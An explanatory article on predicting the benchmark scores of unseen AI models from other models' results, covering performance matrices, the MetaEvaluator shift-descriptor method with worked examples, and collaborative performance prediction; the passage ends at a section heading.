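# Predicting the performance of new AI models from the results of models already evaluated

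## What does it mean to predict a model's score from other models' results?

Performance prediction means estimating a test score that nobody has measured. Developers and users compare AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. People normally find a model's score by running the benchmark. To predict the score instead, they fit a statistical function to the results of other models. The idea goes back to a 1976 paper on choosing algorithms, and three systems from 2026 (BenchPress, ModelLens and MetaEvaluator) apply it to current language and image models.

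People want predicted scores mostly because measuring them is too expensive and slow. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) that a model release now comes with scores on more than 40 benchmarks, and that developers have already run many of these tests repeatedly on intermediate versions. Such evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days.

Sometimes a model can't be scored directly because the test questions have no labels, or correct answers. *Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that wants to query its own database with a new Text2SQL model, which turns plain questions into database queries. The company has no correct queries to compare the model's against, and experts would need weeks to write them. In other cases, there are too many models to test. *ModelLens* (Cai, Mo and colleagues, 2026) points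 out that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of models. It would be impractical to run them all on a new dataset to find the best one.

### A table with holes in it

A performance matrix has a row for each model and a column for each dataset or benchmark. Each cell holds the model's score if somebody has measured it, but most cells are empty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and could fill 23.3% of the cells, up from 7.6% before they dropped the emptiest rows and columns. Cai and colleagues gathered 1.62 million records on about 47,000 models and 9,600 datasets, which would fill at most about one cell in 280. The scores are also not missing at random. They are concentrated among popular models on popular benchmarks, and very few exist for obscure models on obscure benchmarks.

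The models whose results train the predictor make up the reference pool. A model with no results in that training data is an unseen model. The predictor itself is a function:

score = f(model, dataset, metric)

The function f takes features that represent the model and the dataset. Model features might be the model's size, its family (such as Llama or Qwen), a text description, or statistics of its outputs. Dataset features might be the kind of task, a description, or simple counts such as the number of classes. f also needs the metric, the rule used to score outputs, because one model can beat another on accuracy and lose to it on F1, a score that balances missed items against false alarms. Cai and colleagues add the type of task as a fourth input. *Towards More Fine-grained and Reliable NLP Performance Prediction* (2021) formally distinguishes actual performance, which requires an experiment,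 from predicted performance, which requires only features and a fitted function.

A toy matrix shows the simplest version. Four models have taken three benchmarks, except that nobody has run model D on coding.

| | Math | Coding | Knowledge | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 68 | 82 | 90 | 80 |
| Model B | 52 | 58 | 70 | 60 |
| Model C | 42 | 49 | 59 | 50 |
| Model D | 34 | ? | 56 | 45 |
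| Column average | 49 | 63 | 68.75 | 60 |

The eleven known scores average 60. Model D's scores average 45, which is 15 points below that, and the coding scores average 63, which is 3 points above it. The estimate for D's coding score is therefore 60 − 15 + 3 = 48. Another rough method gives nearly the same answer. The model most like D on the other two benchmarks is C, which scored 49 on coding.

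Zeng and Papailiopoulos start from this sum (a global level, a model offset and a benchmark offset) and add a correction for models with uneven profiles. The correction matters if, for instance, D's developers trained it heavily on code, which no average in the table would show. The sum can also be biased because D's average depends on which benchmarks it has taken. Here the bias is small, since D's two scores come from one benchmark harder than coding and one easier. If D's math score were missing instead, its average would come only from easier tests and the estimate would be too high.

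Simple averages can predict scores fairly well. Xia, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Performance for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, predicted the scores of 25 systems that parse the grammar of sentences. Guessing an overall mean gave a typical error of 17.69 points. Guessing the average score of the other systems on the same dataset (a column average) reduced the error to 4.96, and the paper's feature-based predictor reduced it to 3.54. Most of the improvement came from the column average, so a more elaborate predictor should be compared with one.

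### Three tasks, three kinds of information

Predicting one missing score in a mostly full table is the easiest task, because D has other scores and other models have coding scores. A new dataset is harder because it adds an empty column, which has no average to use. The row averages are still available, and a strong model is usually strong on the next test too, so one can still rank the models. A new model, E, adds an empty row. Without any features describing E, the only guess for its score on a dataset is the column average, and every other new model would get the same guess. This is called the cold-start problem, where the prediction has to come from something other than past records.

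Cai and colleagues tested all three tasks and graded the predicted rankings with weighted Kendall's tau, on which 1 is a perfect ranking and −1 a reversed one. Their system scored 0.868 on missing cells, 0.745 on new datasets and 0.402 on new models. These scores come from different test sets, so the size of each drop means little by itself. The order of difficulty also varies between methods, since ZAP, an earlier method in the same comparison, did slightly worse on new datasets (0.253) than on new models (0.307). But both systems did far better on missing cells than on new models, the case most people care about.

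The difficulty of that case depends on what the predictor receives about E. At minimum, it receives a description of E, with its name, size, family and the text its developers published. This doesn't require anyone to run E, and it is how ModelLens works in its basic form.

We can also predict a model's remaining scores from a few measured ones. Suppose someone runs E on math alone and it gets 55, which is 6 above the column average. Adding 6 to the other column averages predicts 69 on coding and about 75 on knowledge. The benchmarks run for this purpose are called a probe set, and filling in the rest is called matrix completion. BenchPress takes this approach, as does MatrixFormer, which predicts a held-out model's scores using 1 to 15 revealed scores (*Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, 2026).

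The remaining possibility is to use E's outputs on unlabelled data. Someone runs E on the company's real questions, without an answer key, and measures how much its outputs differ from those on its training data. A large difference usually means a lower score. MetaEvaluator predicts the score from a short list of such differences, called a shift descriptor. This requires running E but not labelling the company's questions.

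"Without retraining" means that the predictor's shared parameters, which serve every model, stay fixed when E arrives, though a few numbers specific to E may still change. In the toy case, the column averages are shared and the offset of +6 is specific to E. MatrixFormer applies this most strictly, taking the revealed scores as input and changing no weights. Pham and colleagues adjust a small context vector for each new model in a few steps and keep the rest of the predictor fixed. Those steps use accuracies measured by running the new model on other labeled data, so what they call "label-free" prediction still requires labels, just not for the target dataset.

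### Where the idea comes from

Computer scientists first faced this prediction problem when choosing between algorithms. *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems* (Kotthoff, 2012) traces it to John Rice, who in 1976 proposed mapping every pair of a problem and an algorithm to a performance, which is what the performance matrix records. Rice then added features of the problems, so that an algorithm could also be chosen for problems nobody had tried, and called the search for good features "one of the most important, yet nebulous, aspects" of the subject.

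Many of the methods that followed used features that described only the problem. *Unlock the Power of Algorithm Features* (2024) separates these methods, which follow Rice, from another group that describes the algorithms as well. Leaving the algorithms undescribed does no harm as long as the list of algorithms never changes, but it gives a method no way to predict how a new algorithm will perform.

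Automated machine learning (AutoML) software picks and tunes a learning method for a given dataset. AutoML researchers treated this choice as meta-learning, which means learning across many earlier tasks so that a new one needs little data. The survey *Meta-Learning* (Vanschoren, 2018) lists the usual dataset features: the number of examples and classes, the skewness of the values, and the entropy of the class labels. In *Distribution-Based Invariant Deep Networks for Learning Meta-Features*, De Bie, Rakotoarison and colleagues (2020) write that researchers had discussed such features for over 40 years, and they train a neural network to produce the features instead of designing them by hand.

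In *OBOE*, Yang, Akimoto and colleagues (2018) predicted errors without using descriptions of the datasets. They built a matrix of the errors of many learning methods on many datasets and summarised each method and each dataset in a few numbers. For a new dataset, they ran several fast methods, fitted the dataset's numbers to the results by least squares with the methods' numbers held fixed, and used the fit to predict the errors of the other methods. In *Quick-Tune*, Pineda Arango, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) trained a predictor on more than 20,000 trial settings for adapting 24 pretrained image models to a range of datasets. Both systems made predictions for new datasets with a fixed set of models. The 2026 systems also have to handle new models.

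Language researchers took up the problem of predicting missing scores around 2020. Xia and colleagues found that English to Spanish was the only language pair tested in all six papers they examined on finding word translations. They trained decision trees to predict scores on nine tasks from features of the languages and datasets. In a small comparison on one of those tasks, ten published machine-translation researchers guessed translation scores with a typical error of 7.29 points, even after studying the earlier results, while the predictor's typical error was 6.04. Papay, Klinger and Padó (2020), in *Dissecting Span Identification Tasks with Performance Prediction*, chose a plain linear regression over 12 model designs, partly because they wanted to use its weights to learn why a design suits a task.

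In a separate line of work, researchers estimated how accurate a classifier is when the test data has no labels. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) shows that the predictions of several classifiers can be enough to do this, under standard assumptions about their independence. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) combines agreement between classifiers with logical constraints. For example, if two classes exclude each other and an item is assigned to both, at least one classifier is wrong.

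Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, needed only one classifier. They made thousands of altered copies of a labelled image set, with new backgrounds, rotations and colours, and measured the classifier's accuracy on each copy. Accuracy fell steadily as a copy's distance from the training data increased (a rank correlation of about −0.91), so they fitted a regression to predict accuracy from distance. Their simplest regression predicted 26.3% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, where the true figure was 25.5%, and 50.1% on the USPS set of scanned digits, where the true figure was 64.1%. Each new classifier also needed its own regression. MetaEvaluator also predicts accuracy from distance, but tries to avoid fitting a new regression for each classifier.

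### How wrong is a prediction?

Valid measures of error can give very different values for the same predictions. Suppose five predictions miss by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40 points. The mean absolute error, or average miss, is 10 points. The median absolute error, or middle miss, is 3. The root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared miss, is about 18.

Pham and colleagues report the mean error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report the median, arguing that a few large misses would dominate a mean and hide the typical case. The median is reasonable for describing typical accuracy, but it doesn't measure how large the worst misses are, and their figures can't be compared directly with MetaEvaluator's. The "typical errors" quoted above from Xia and colleagues are root mean squares. Percentage errors depend on the size of the score, so a miss of 3 points is 50% of a score of 6 but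 about 3% of a score of 90. Some predictors also give a prediction interval, such as "between 39 and 57, with 90% probability", which one checks by counting how often the true score falls inside.

Unlike these measures, Kendall's tau measures how well a prediction orders the models. It is the number of pairs of models that the prediction puts in the right order, minus the number it puts in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Three models form three pairs, so swapping two neighbours gives (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33, whether the swap is at the top or the bottom. The weighted version penalizes mistakes near the top more. One common scheme gives each pair a weight of 1/rank for one model plus 1/rank for the other. With three models, swapping the top two then gives 0.18, and swapping the bottom two gives 0.55. A fully reversed list scores −1 in either version, which *A Weighted Correlation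 Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) treats as a basic condition for any measure of this kind.

Predictions can have a small average error and still rank models wrongly. Suppose four models have true scores of 81, 80, 79 and 78, and their predicted scores are 78, 79, 80 and 81. The errors are 3, 1, 1 and 3 points, so the mean absolute error is only 2 points, but the predicted ranking is exactly backwards and Kendall's tau is −1. If every prediction is instead 20 points too low, the mean absolute error is 20 points, but the ranking is perfect and tau is 1. Someone who wants to know whether a model clears a fixed bar needs accurate scores, while someone choosing among several good models needs an accurate ranking.

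The best models on a benchmark often score within a few points of each other, and measured scores are also unreliable for differences that small. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite differences of 1 to 3 points between runs of the same model with the same prompts, and of more than 5 points when the testing software changes.

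## How can a predictor adapt to a new model without being retrained?

Deng and Zheng's regression from distance to accuracy worked for only one classifier at a time. Two models can lose very different amounts of accuracy from the same change in data, so a regression fitted to one predicts the other's accuracy poorly. MetaEvaluator, which Pham and colleagues presented at the KDD data-mining conference in August 2026, predicts an unseen model's accuracy on unlabelled data using a single regression shared by all models, plus a small set of adjustable numbers for each model.

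Pham and colleagues treat each reference model as a separate meta-learning task. Training repeatedly simulates the arrival of a new model by fitting a few numbers to some of a reference model's known results, then checking whether they help to predict that model's results on other data. Fitting a single function to the pooled records of all the reference models would be simpler, but that function would predict the same accuracy for any two models with the same shift descriptor, even if one of them is far more accurate on unfamiliar data.

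### Measuring the shift

The shift descriptor comes from FusionSQL, an earlier system for Text2SQL alone, which *An Efficient and Effective Evaluator for Text2SQL Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail. To compute it, one runs the model on its training data and on the target data and keeps a hidden vector for each example, the list of numbers in the model's last layer averaged over the text. For Qwen2.5-72B that list has 8,192 entries. Another model's list may be shorter, and its entries mean something else, so vectors from different models can't be compared directly. But the distance between two sets of vectors from the same model is an ordinary number, whichever model they came from.

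The descriptor joins three such measurements, SD = [SD_F, SD_M, SD_SW]. As a simple example, suppose each hidden vector is a single number. The training examples give S = 3, 3, 5, 5, with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, and the target examples give T = 3, 5, 5, 11, with mean 6 and standard deviation 3.

The Fréchet part compares the averages and spreads of the two sets. In its textbook form, treating each entry of the vector separately, it is

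SD_F = ‖μ_T − μ_S‖² + ‖σ_T − σ_S‖²

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Here that gives (6 − 4)² + (3 − 1)² = 8. FusionSQL uses the same term for the means but compares the variances as ratios (9 to 1 in this example). Its exact recipe is hard to recover. For one pair of datasets the published means and variances give about 0.57 by the textbook formula, while the listed value is 0.88.

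The Mahalanobis part picks out unusual examples. It measures how far each target example x_j lies from the training mean, in units of the training spread, and keeps the mean and standard deviation of those distances:

r_j = ‖(x_j − μ_S) / σ_S‖, SD_M = [mean of r, standard deviation of r]

The four distances are 1, 1, 1 and 7, so SD_M = [2.5, 2.6]. All of the spread comes from the one outlying example, which in practice might be a rare kind of query that the model gets wrong.

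The sliced Wasserstein part compares the shapes of the two sets. With single numbers, one sorts both sets, pairs them off and takes the root mean square of the gaps. The gaps here are 0, 2, 0 and 6, which gives √10, or about 3.16. Vectors with thousands of entries have no natural order to sort by, so the method projects them onto L different directions u_l, computes this distance W₂ along each, and averages:

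SD_SW = (1/L) Σ W₂(S·u_l, T·u_l)

FusionSQL uses 24 to 34 directions. Some follow the main lines along which the data vary and the rest are random.

The parts overlap, but each can reflect a change that another does not. If the target examples were 3, 3, 9 and 9, their mean and standard deviation would still be 6 and 3, so the Fréchet part would still be 8. The Mahalanobis part would change to [3, 2] and the Wasserstein part to 2.83.

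None of them depends on direction, though. The mirror image of T around the training mean is 5, 3, 3, −3, and it has the same descriptor as T. A move towards easier questions can therefore look like a move towards harder ones. In tests of FusionSQL with Qwen2.5-72B, Pham and colleagues found that accuracy usually fell steeply with distance, but hardly fell on some distant targets that were easy. The correlation between accuracy and distance was about −0.9 in two transfers between benchmarks.

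They also compute values for four transfers from 450 examples, after compressing each vector to four numbers. WikiSQL has questions about single tables, Spider has questions that span several tables, and BIRD has business and research questions. SParC and CoSQL consist of conversations.

| Training data → target | Fréchet | Mahalanobis (one number) | Sliced Wasserstein | Plain distance between means |
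|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider → BIRD | 0.88 | 3.15 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| BIRD → WikiSQL | 2.10 | 2.40 | 1.70 | 0.29 |
| WikiSQL → Spider | 4.92 | 5.41 | 1.25 | 0.32 |
| SParC → CoSQL | 0.79 | 6.05 | 0.27 | 0.43 |

The distance between means barely changes across the four transfers, which is the argument for using a richer measure. But the values don't track difficulty in any simple way either. SParC to CoSQL is the mildest transfer, and FusionSQL's predictions were most accurate there, yet it has the largest Mahalanobis value. Converting these values into a predicted accuracy therefore requires a fitted function.

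### One shared function and a context vector

MetaEvaluator's function is

predicted accuracy = g(SD, ctx)

where g is a small neural network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Its weights, θ, are the same for every model. The context vector ctx holds 512 numbers belonging to one model, and it enters the network alongside the shift descriptor. Pham and colleagues describe it as encoding things like the model's architecture family and training regime. Nobody types those facts in, however. The 512 numbers take whatever values make the predictions for that model more accurate.

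Suppose the descriptor (SD) and the context (ctx) are each a single number, and the shared function predicts a score of 80 − 5 × SD + ctx. The slope of −5 comes from the reference pool, while ctx is fitted to the new model. The new model scores 77 on a labelled subset with SD = 2 and 70 on another with SD = 3. Without ctx, the function gives 70 and 65, so the gaps are 7 and 5, and the best single offset is ctx = 6. On an unlabelled target with SD = 6, the predicted score is 80 − 30 + 6 = 56.

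To find the shared weights, Pham and colleagues split their labelled corpus into a training part and a validation part and alternate between two updates. The inner loop takes one reference model m at a time. It samples a batch of b subsets from the training part, computes a shift descriptor SD_i for each, looks up the model's true accuracy M_i on each, and measures the error:

L_train(m) = √[ (1/b) Σ (g(SD_i, ctx_m) − M_i)² ]

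It then moves only the context vector, a small step in the direction that reduces this error:

ctx_m ← ctx_m − α × (gradient of L_train with respect to ctx_m)

The outer loop computes the same kind of error, L_val, on subsets from the validation part. This time it holds all the context vectors still and moves the shared weights:

θ ← θ − β × (gradient of L_val with respect to θ)

Here α and β are step sizes, and training repeats the cycle up to 100 times. The two loops use different subsets, so the shared weights improve only when a context vector fitted on one subset also helps on the other.

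For a new model, the procedure repeats the inner loop and leaves out the outer one:

1. Start a fresh context vector.
2. Run the new model on subsets from the labelled training part, and record the shift descriptor and the accuracy for each.
3. Adjust the context vector in about three gradient steps, with θ fixed.
4. Run the model on the unlabelled target, compute its shift descriptor, and read off g(SD, ctx).

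MetaEvaluator uses a neural network and gradient steps to adapt to a new model, and reports that this takes one to two minutes per model. OBOE handled new datasets in much the same way, but used least squares instead.

### The training corpus

A regression like this needs thousands of examples of a shift and the resulting accuracy, but there aren't thousands of real benchmarks. Pham and colleagues therefore generated MetaDataset, a corpus of about 3.37 million question-SQL pairs and 2.49 million images, and drew 30,000 subsets of 10,000 examples each from it to use as small benchmarks.

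The SQL part has the same number of examples as the corpus behind FusionSQL and was built in much the same way. The authors started from real tables, used GPT-5 to clean them and join them into databases, and generated queries ranging from simple look-ups to nested analytics. They paired each query with questions in several styles. Some questions contain irrelevant details. For example, one asks for the ten "coolest" customers who recently went viral on TikTok, with their emails, but the database has no data about TikTok and the correct query leaves that condition out.

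For the images, a vision-language model proposed edits to existing photographs and a diffusion model carried them out. The edits changed the lighting, surface material, camera, background, or context (such as weather or motion blur). A mild shift uses one kind of edit, and a strong shift combines at least three. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption, then removed pictures that no longer matched their labels. This keeps the labels right but probably also removes some of the hardest images, because other classifiers may well misclassify the pictures that CLIP can't recognise.

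How the subsets are drawn matters as much as how many there are. If a model is right 70% of the time, its accuracy on random subsets of 10,000 examples will vary by only about half a point, which leaves the regression almost nothing to learn from. So the subsets have to be made different deliberately. The SQL subsets vary in their databases, query types and wording, and the image subsets in their classes, backgrounds and styles. The corpus is varied enough to allow this. In the FusionSQL tests, Qwen2.5-72B returned the right result for 86.5% of the simple queries and 59.8% of the most complex ones.

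The subsets also overlap heavily. Drawing 30,000 subsets of 10,000 examples each takes 300 million draws from fewer than 6 million examples, so the average example appears in about 50 subsets. The 30,000 records therefore carry less information than records from 30,000 separate benchmarks would. Error still fell as the number of subsets grew to 30,000, then levelled off.

The variety of the training data seems to matter more than the amount. Pham and colleagues trained FusionSQL on subsets from several sources and found that WikiSQL gave larger errors than the synthetic corpus whenever the subsets were the same size. Subsets of only 2,000 examples from the synthetic corpus reduced the error to about 6 points.

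### Accuracy on unseen models

Pham and colleagues tested MetaEvaluator on five Text2SQL models, ranging from Gemma-2-2B to Llama-3-70B, and five image classifiers, including ConvNeXt-Tiny and DeiT-Small. None of these models were in the reference pool. For each model, they averaged the error over several transfers from a training dataset to an unseen target.

Most of the methods in the comparison estimate accuracy for one model at a time, without labels for the new data. AutoEval is Deng and Zheng's regression. DoC, the difference of confidences, estimates the loss of accuracy from the fall in a model's average confidence. ATC sets a confidence threshold on labelled data. If a classifier is right on 80% of that data, the threshold is set so that 80% of its answers exceed it. If only 65% of its answers on the new data exceed that threshold, the estimated accuracy is 65%. Both confidence methods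 fail when a model stays confident while getting more answers wrong, and in these tests both consistently overestimated accuracy.

AGD retrains the model and uses disagreement between the copies, while SelfTrainEns trains extra models and uses their agreement. PseudoAutoEval relies on machine-made labels with some human correction. NL2SQL-BUGS checks individual SQL queries for mistakes in meaning. Two simpler baselines, KNN and Top-k, use the same shift descriptors as MetaEvaluator to find the labelled datasets most similar to the target, then average the new model's scores on them.

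| Method | Mean absolute error, Text2SQL | Mean absolute error, images |
|---|---|---|
| ATC | 17.72 | 17.49 |
| DoC | 15.86 | 16.55 |
| AGD | 15.04 | 15.55 |
| PseudoAutoEval | 14.24 | 14.01 |
| AutoEval | 12.02 | 11.80 |
| KNN | 10.18 | 10.18 |
| SelfTrainEns | – | 11.30 as printed, 10.10 from its row |
| Top-k | 9.74 | 9.74 |
| NL2SQL-BUGS | 9.61 | – |
| MetaEvaluator | 3.66 | 3.76 |

The paper gives the SelfTrainEns average as 11.30, which is impossible because its five entries run from 9.28 to 10.63. The correct mean is 10.10. Top-k beats SelfTrainEns with either figure, although the text calls SelfTrainEns the strongest image baseline. KNN and Top-k also have identical averages in the two columns, to two decimal places, although their entries for individual models differ. That may be chance, but it is worth checking against the raw results. Neither problem is nearly large enough to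 close a gap of 6 points.

MetaEvaluator's average error also varies little across language models of very different sizes, from 3.41 to 3.88 points. The 95% intervals, about ±0.8 points, show the uncertainty in the average error, not the range likely to contain any one model's true score. Pham and colleagues list predicting such a range among their aims, but their results are single estimates.

An error of 3.7 points is about the average error you would get by labelling 100 randomly chosen examples and counting the correct answers, if the model is right about 70% of the time. Saving those 100 labels could be worthwhile for a company that needs weeks of expert work to write queries, but for a simple image task it saves only an afternoon.

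The comparison leaves out the simplest baseline, which is to guess the new model's average accuracy over the labelled subsets for every target. This guess does well when accuracies don't vary much, and there is a hint of this in earlier work. Pham and colleagues report errors below 6 points for FusionSQL, with correlations of only 0.53 to 0.70 between predicted and true accuracy, so the predictions account for less than half of the variation. However, KNN and Top-k are more careful versions of the same guess and still miss by about 10 points, so a constant guess would be unlikely to get its error near 4 points.

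Another label-free approach is also missing. *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models*, by Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei, compared ways of judging a generated query without a correct one. For models whose internals are hidden, the best methods were based on consistency, meaning they check whether a model gives agreeing answers when asked more than once. Averaging these judgements over a dataset could give an estimate of the model's accuracy. This would be a natural rival because it needs neither a reference pool nor a labelled corpus.

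FusionSQL's results offer a comparison for what the context vector might add. FusionSQL's error averaged 3.9 points over five transfers on five models whose own results were used to train it. On five unseen models, a version that adapted all of its weights averaged 6.2. MetaEvaluator's error on unseen models was 3.66 points, about as low as FusionSQL's on familiar ones. Adaptation may therefore have removed nearly all of the extra error on new models, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two papers used different test models and transfers.

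Many commercial models give users only text, not hidden vectors. For these, Pham and colleagues passed the model's written answers through BERT, an older language model, with frozen weights, and computed the shift descriptor from BERT's vectors. They tested this on GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and two open models treated the same way. The error averaged 4.71 points. The best alternative, LTV, which trains a checker on a black-box model's outputs, averaged 10.87, and DoC averaged 16.84.

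Losing the hidden vectors thus seems to add about a point of error, though this was measured on a different set of models. The choice of encoder can make a much larger difference. When Pham and colleagues applied FusionSQL to older rule-based systems, which have no hidden vectors, encoding the examples with BERT gave errors of 8 to 9 points. Using vectors from Qwen2.5-72B raised the errors to between 12 and 14 points. They attribute this to the larger model's vectors being very sensitive to formatting. A bigger encoder can therefore make predictions worse, so anyone who replaces BERT with a newer encoder would have to test the result.

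### Why adapt a small vector and not every weight?

Pham and colleagues compared the context vector with six established meta-learning methods. They kept the network, descriptors, data and training budget the same and changed only how the predictor adapts to a model.

| Method | What changes for a new model | Mean absolute error | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | nothing; compares with learned prototypes | 12.45 | 0 |
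| MAML | all weights | 11.63 | 12 |
| Reptile | all weights | 9.12 | 9 |
| FO-MAML | all weights | 8.88 | 10 |
| ANIL | the final layer | 8.47 | 8 |
| Meta-SGD | all weights, each with its own step size | 8.21 | 9 |
| MetaEvaluator | the context vector | 3.26 | 3 |

MAML searches for starting weights from which a few gradient steps give a good predictor for any one task. This requires calculating how a change in the starting weights would alter the result of those steps, which takes a lot of computation and can be unstable. FO-MAML omits that calculation. Reptile just moves the starting weights towards the weights reached after those steps.

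The most obvious advantage of a small vector is that it has less room to fit noise. Meta-SGD stores a step size for every weight it adapts, so full adaptation changes about 380,000 numbers by the paper's count, while MetaEvaluator changes 512. In the toy example, if the new model's true line is 86 − 5 × SD, its measured scores of 77 and 70 are each one point off. Adjusting only the offset gave 56 on the target, which is exactly right. Refitting the slope as well gives the line 91 − 7 × SD and a prediction of 49, which is 7 points too low because the new slope fits the errors in the measured scores.

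Adapting only the offset makes the prediction less accurate if the new model's score falls at a different rate from those of the reference models. Suppose it loses 10 points per unit of shift, and scores 77 and 67 on the two subsets. The best offset is now 4.5 and the prediction for the target is 54.5, but the true score would be 37. Adapting the slope would have given the correct score. So a small context works when the reference pool already captures how models tend to degrade, and error does rise when the pool has few models related to the new one.

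MetaEvaluator's vector can do more than shift the answer up or down. The first layer of the network computes something like

max(0, A·SD + B·ctx + c)

where A, B and c are shared. Changing ctx moves the point at which each of the 256 units switches on, and this can make the prediction more or less steep as well as higher or lower. It can't alter A, the way the network combines the parts of the descriptor. The adaptation is therefore a choice among response curves that the shared weights already contain.

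Pham and colleagues give a different reason. When every model adapts all the weights, they argue, updates that suit one model can spoil the predictor for another. This interference is plausible, but the results in their table suggest that neither it nor the number of adapted weights is the full explanation. ANIL also keeps most of the network fixed and adapts only the last layer, but its error is more than 5 points higher than MetaEvaluator's.

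The difference may arise because MetaEvaluator's published algorithm keeps each reference model's context vector from one training round to the next, while MAML and ANIL restart every model from the common weights each time. A context vector can therefore receive up to 100 updates, and the shared weights are trained alongside vectors that already fit their models well. A new model's vector gets only three steps, and it is a little surprising that three are enough. An experiment that reset the context vectors every round would show how much keeping them matters.

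The context vector's measured advantage may also be too large. MAML does worse here than FO-MAML, an approximation of it that needs less computation, which suggests that MAML trained badly in this setting. Reptile's error of 9.12 points is also well above the 6.2 that Pham and colleagues got from Reptile in FusionSQL, with hidden layers of the same sizes, the same descriptors and apparently the same SQL corpus. The tests were not identical, but if 6.2 is nearer to the error Reptile can achieve, the context vector's advantage over it is closer to 3 points than to 6.

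FusionSQL also supplies some independent evidence that adapting a whole network on little data can backfire. Its authors tried fine-tuning the predictor on a labelled 10% or 25% of the target dataset, which ought to have helped. The average error went up slightly on four of the five transfers, from 4.2 to 4.6 points on BIRD for example. They explain that a small labelled sample contains mostly common queries and pulls the predictor towards them. (Anyone who had labels for 10% of BIRD could of course just measure the accuracy on those 1,270 or so questions, and would typically be off by about one point.)

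### What "label-free" leaves out

The adaptation step still needs labelled subsets, but this is much less demanding than labelling the target because the labels already exist. The generator wrote each SQL query before its question, and the edited images kept the labels of the originals. Everyone has to use the same corpus, since Pham and colleagues warn that switching to a different labelled split would push the context vector away from the region where the shared weights can use it. A company therefore can't substitute a few hundred labelled questions of its own. For a new kind of task, such as speech, someone would first have to build a labelled corpus and evaluate a pool of reference models on it.

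Another risk of relying on one fixed corpus is that developers may train later models on it. Those models would score too well in the adaptation step, and their context vectors would then inflate predictions everywhere else. This could easily happen by accident, because large synthetic SQL collections are attractive training material.

The other requirement, examples from the model's training data, is harder to meet because developers of commercial models keep that data secret. The shift descriptor compares the model's outputs on these examples with its outputs on the target. BERT can stand in for the hidden vectors, but one still needs training examples to run the model on. Pham and colleagues report results for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro without naming the data they used as training examples.

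For FusionSQL, in the earlier paper, Pham and colleagues fine-tuned open models for Text2SQL. "Training data" there meant the dataset they used for fine-tuning, such as Spider, rather than the much larger body of text used to train the original model. The MetaEvaluator tests also transfer from a source dataset to a target, so the source dataset may have served as the starting point for the commercial models too.

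If so, the method could still work, because the adaptation step would measure every shift from the same starting point, and the context vector could compensate for much of the difference between that starting point and the true training data. But the descriptor would no longer measure how unfamiliar the target is to the model. GPT-5.1 may well have been trained on WikiSQL, Spider and BIRD. BIRD would then be far from Spider by this measure but not new to the model. The choice of starting point would also affect the prediction, so anyone trying to reproduce the 4.71-point result would need to know which one was used.

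## How can a predictor rank models from their descriptions alone?

MetaEvaluator can predict a new model's accuracy only after the model has been run on a large labelled corpus, which isn't feasible for every model on Hugging Face. ModelLens avoids this step by ranking models from their names, sizes, families and descriptions, using what it has learned from the published scores of other models.

### An early version with 72 models

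Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models*, borrowed a method from recommender systems, which predict how a customer will rate a film from other customers' ratings. They treated models as the customers and benchmarks as the films. Using papers, model pages and leaderboards, they could fill 56% of the cells in a matrix of 72 language models and 29 tasks.

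The simplest version, matrix factorisation, gives each model i a list of ten numbers, p_i, and each task j another ten, q_j. The predicted score is the sum of their products:

score = Σ_k p_ik × q_jk

Training adjusts all the lists until these sums match the known scores. If each list has two numbers, a model with (0.9, 0.4) and a task with (0.5, 0.5) would give a predicted score of 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65, or 65%. Nobody decides what the numbers stand for, though one might end up tracking something like mathematical skill.

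A second version passes the two lists through a small neural network, which can combine them in more complicated ways. A third also gives the network 12 facts about the model, such as its family, size and amount of training data, and four facts about the task, such as the ability it tests. The last version uses only these facts, without the lists.

| Predictor | Mean absolute error, in points | Exact rank correct |
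|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 9.5 | 44% |
| Network with learned lists | 8.9 | 42% |
| Network with learned lists and facts | 7.9 | 45% |
| Network with facts only | 8.6 | 33% |

Using the facts alone gave smaller errors than factorisation but worse rankings. These differences are fairly uncertain, because each test used only about 58 scores (5% of those known) and was repeated on five random splits. Zhang and colleagues also found that published scores for the same model on the same task often vary by up to 10 points, so some of the error comes from noise in the data.

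In those tests, the predictor filled in missing cells. When it predicted the scores of large models that had none yet, its root mean square error was about 17 points, compared with 14 points for a scaling law, here a curve relating size to score that was fitted to smaller models of the same family. Adding two of the large model's own scores reduced the predictor's error to 12 points. Completely new tasks could be harder still. On the coding benchmark HumanEval, the error was 35 points with no earlier HumanEval scores and 28 points with scores from two models.

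The version in these tests used the learned lists as well as the facts, which may have worsened its predictions for new models. If a model has no scores, training never adjusts its list, so the prediction uses the list's arbitrary starting numbers. ModelLens has a way to avoid this problem.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much each fact contributed by blanking it out together with every possible set of the others. The amount of training data and the model family mattered most, well ahead of the number of parameters. Size may still be important, because it overlaps with other facts in the list, such as computing power and the number of layers, and the estimated contribution is split among them. Zhang and colleagues entered a zero wherever a developer had not disclosed a fact. A zero for training data may therefore just indicate a closed commercial model, such as GPT-4, and closed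 models tend to score well.

### How ModelLens scores a model

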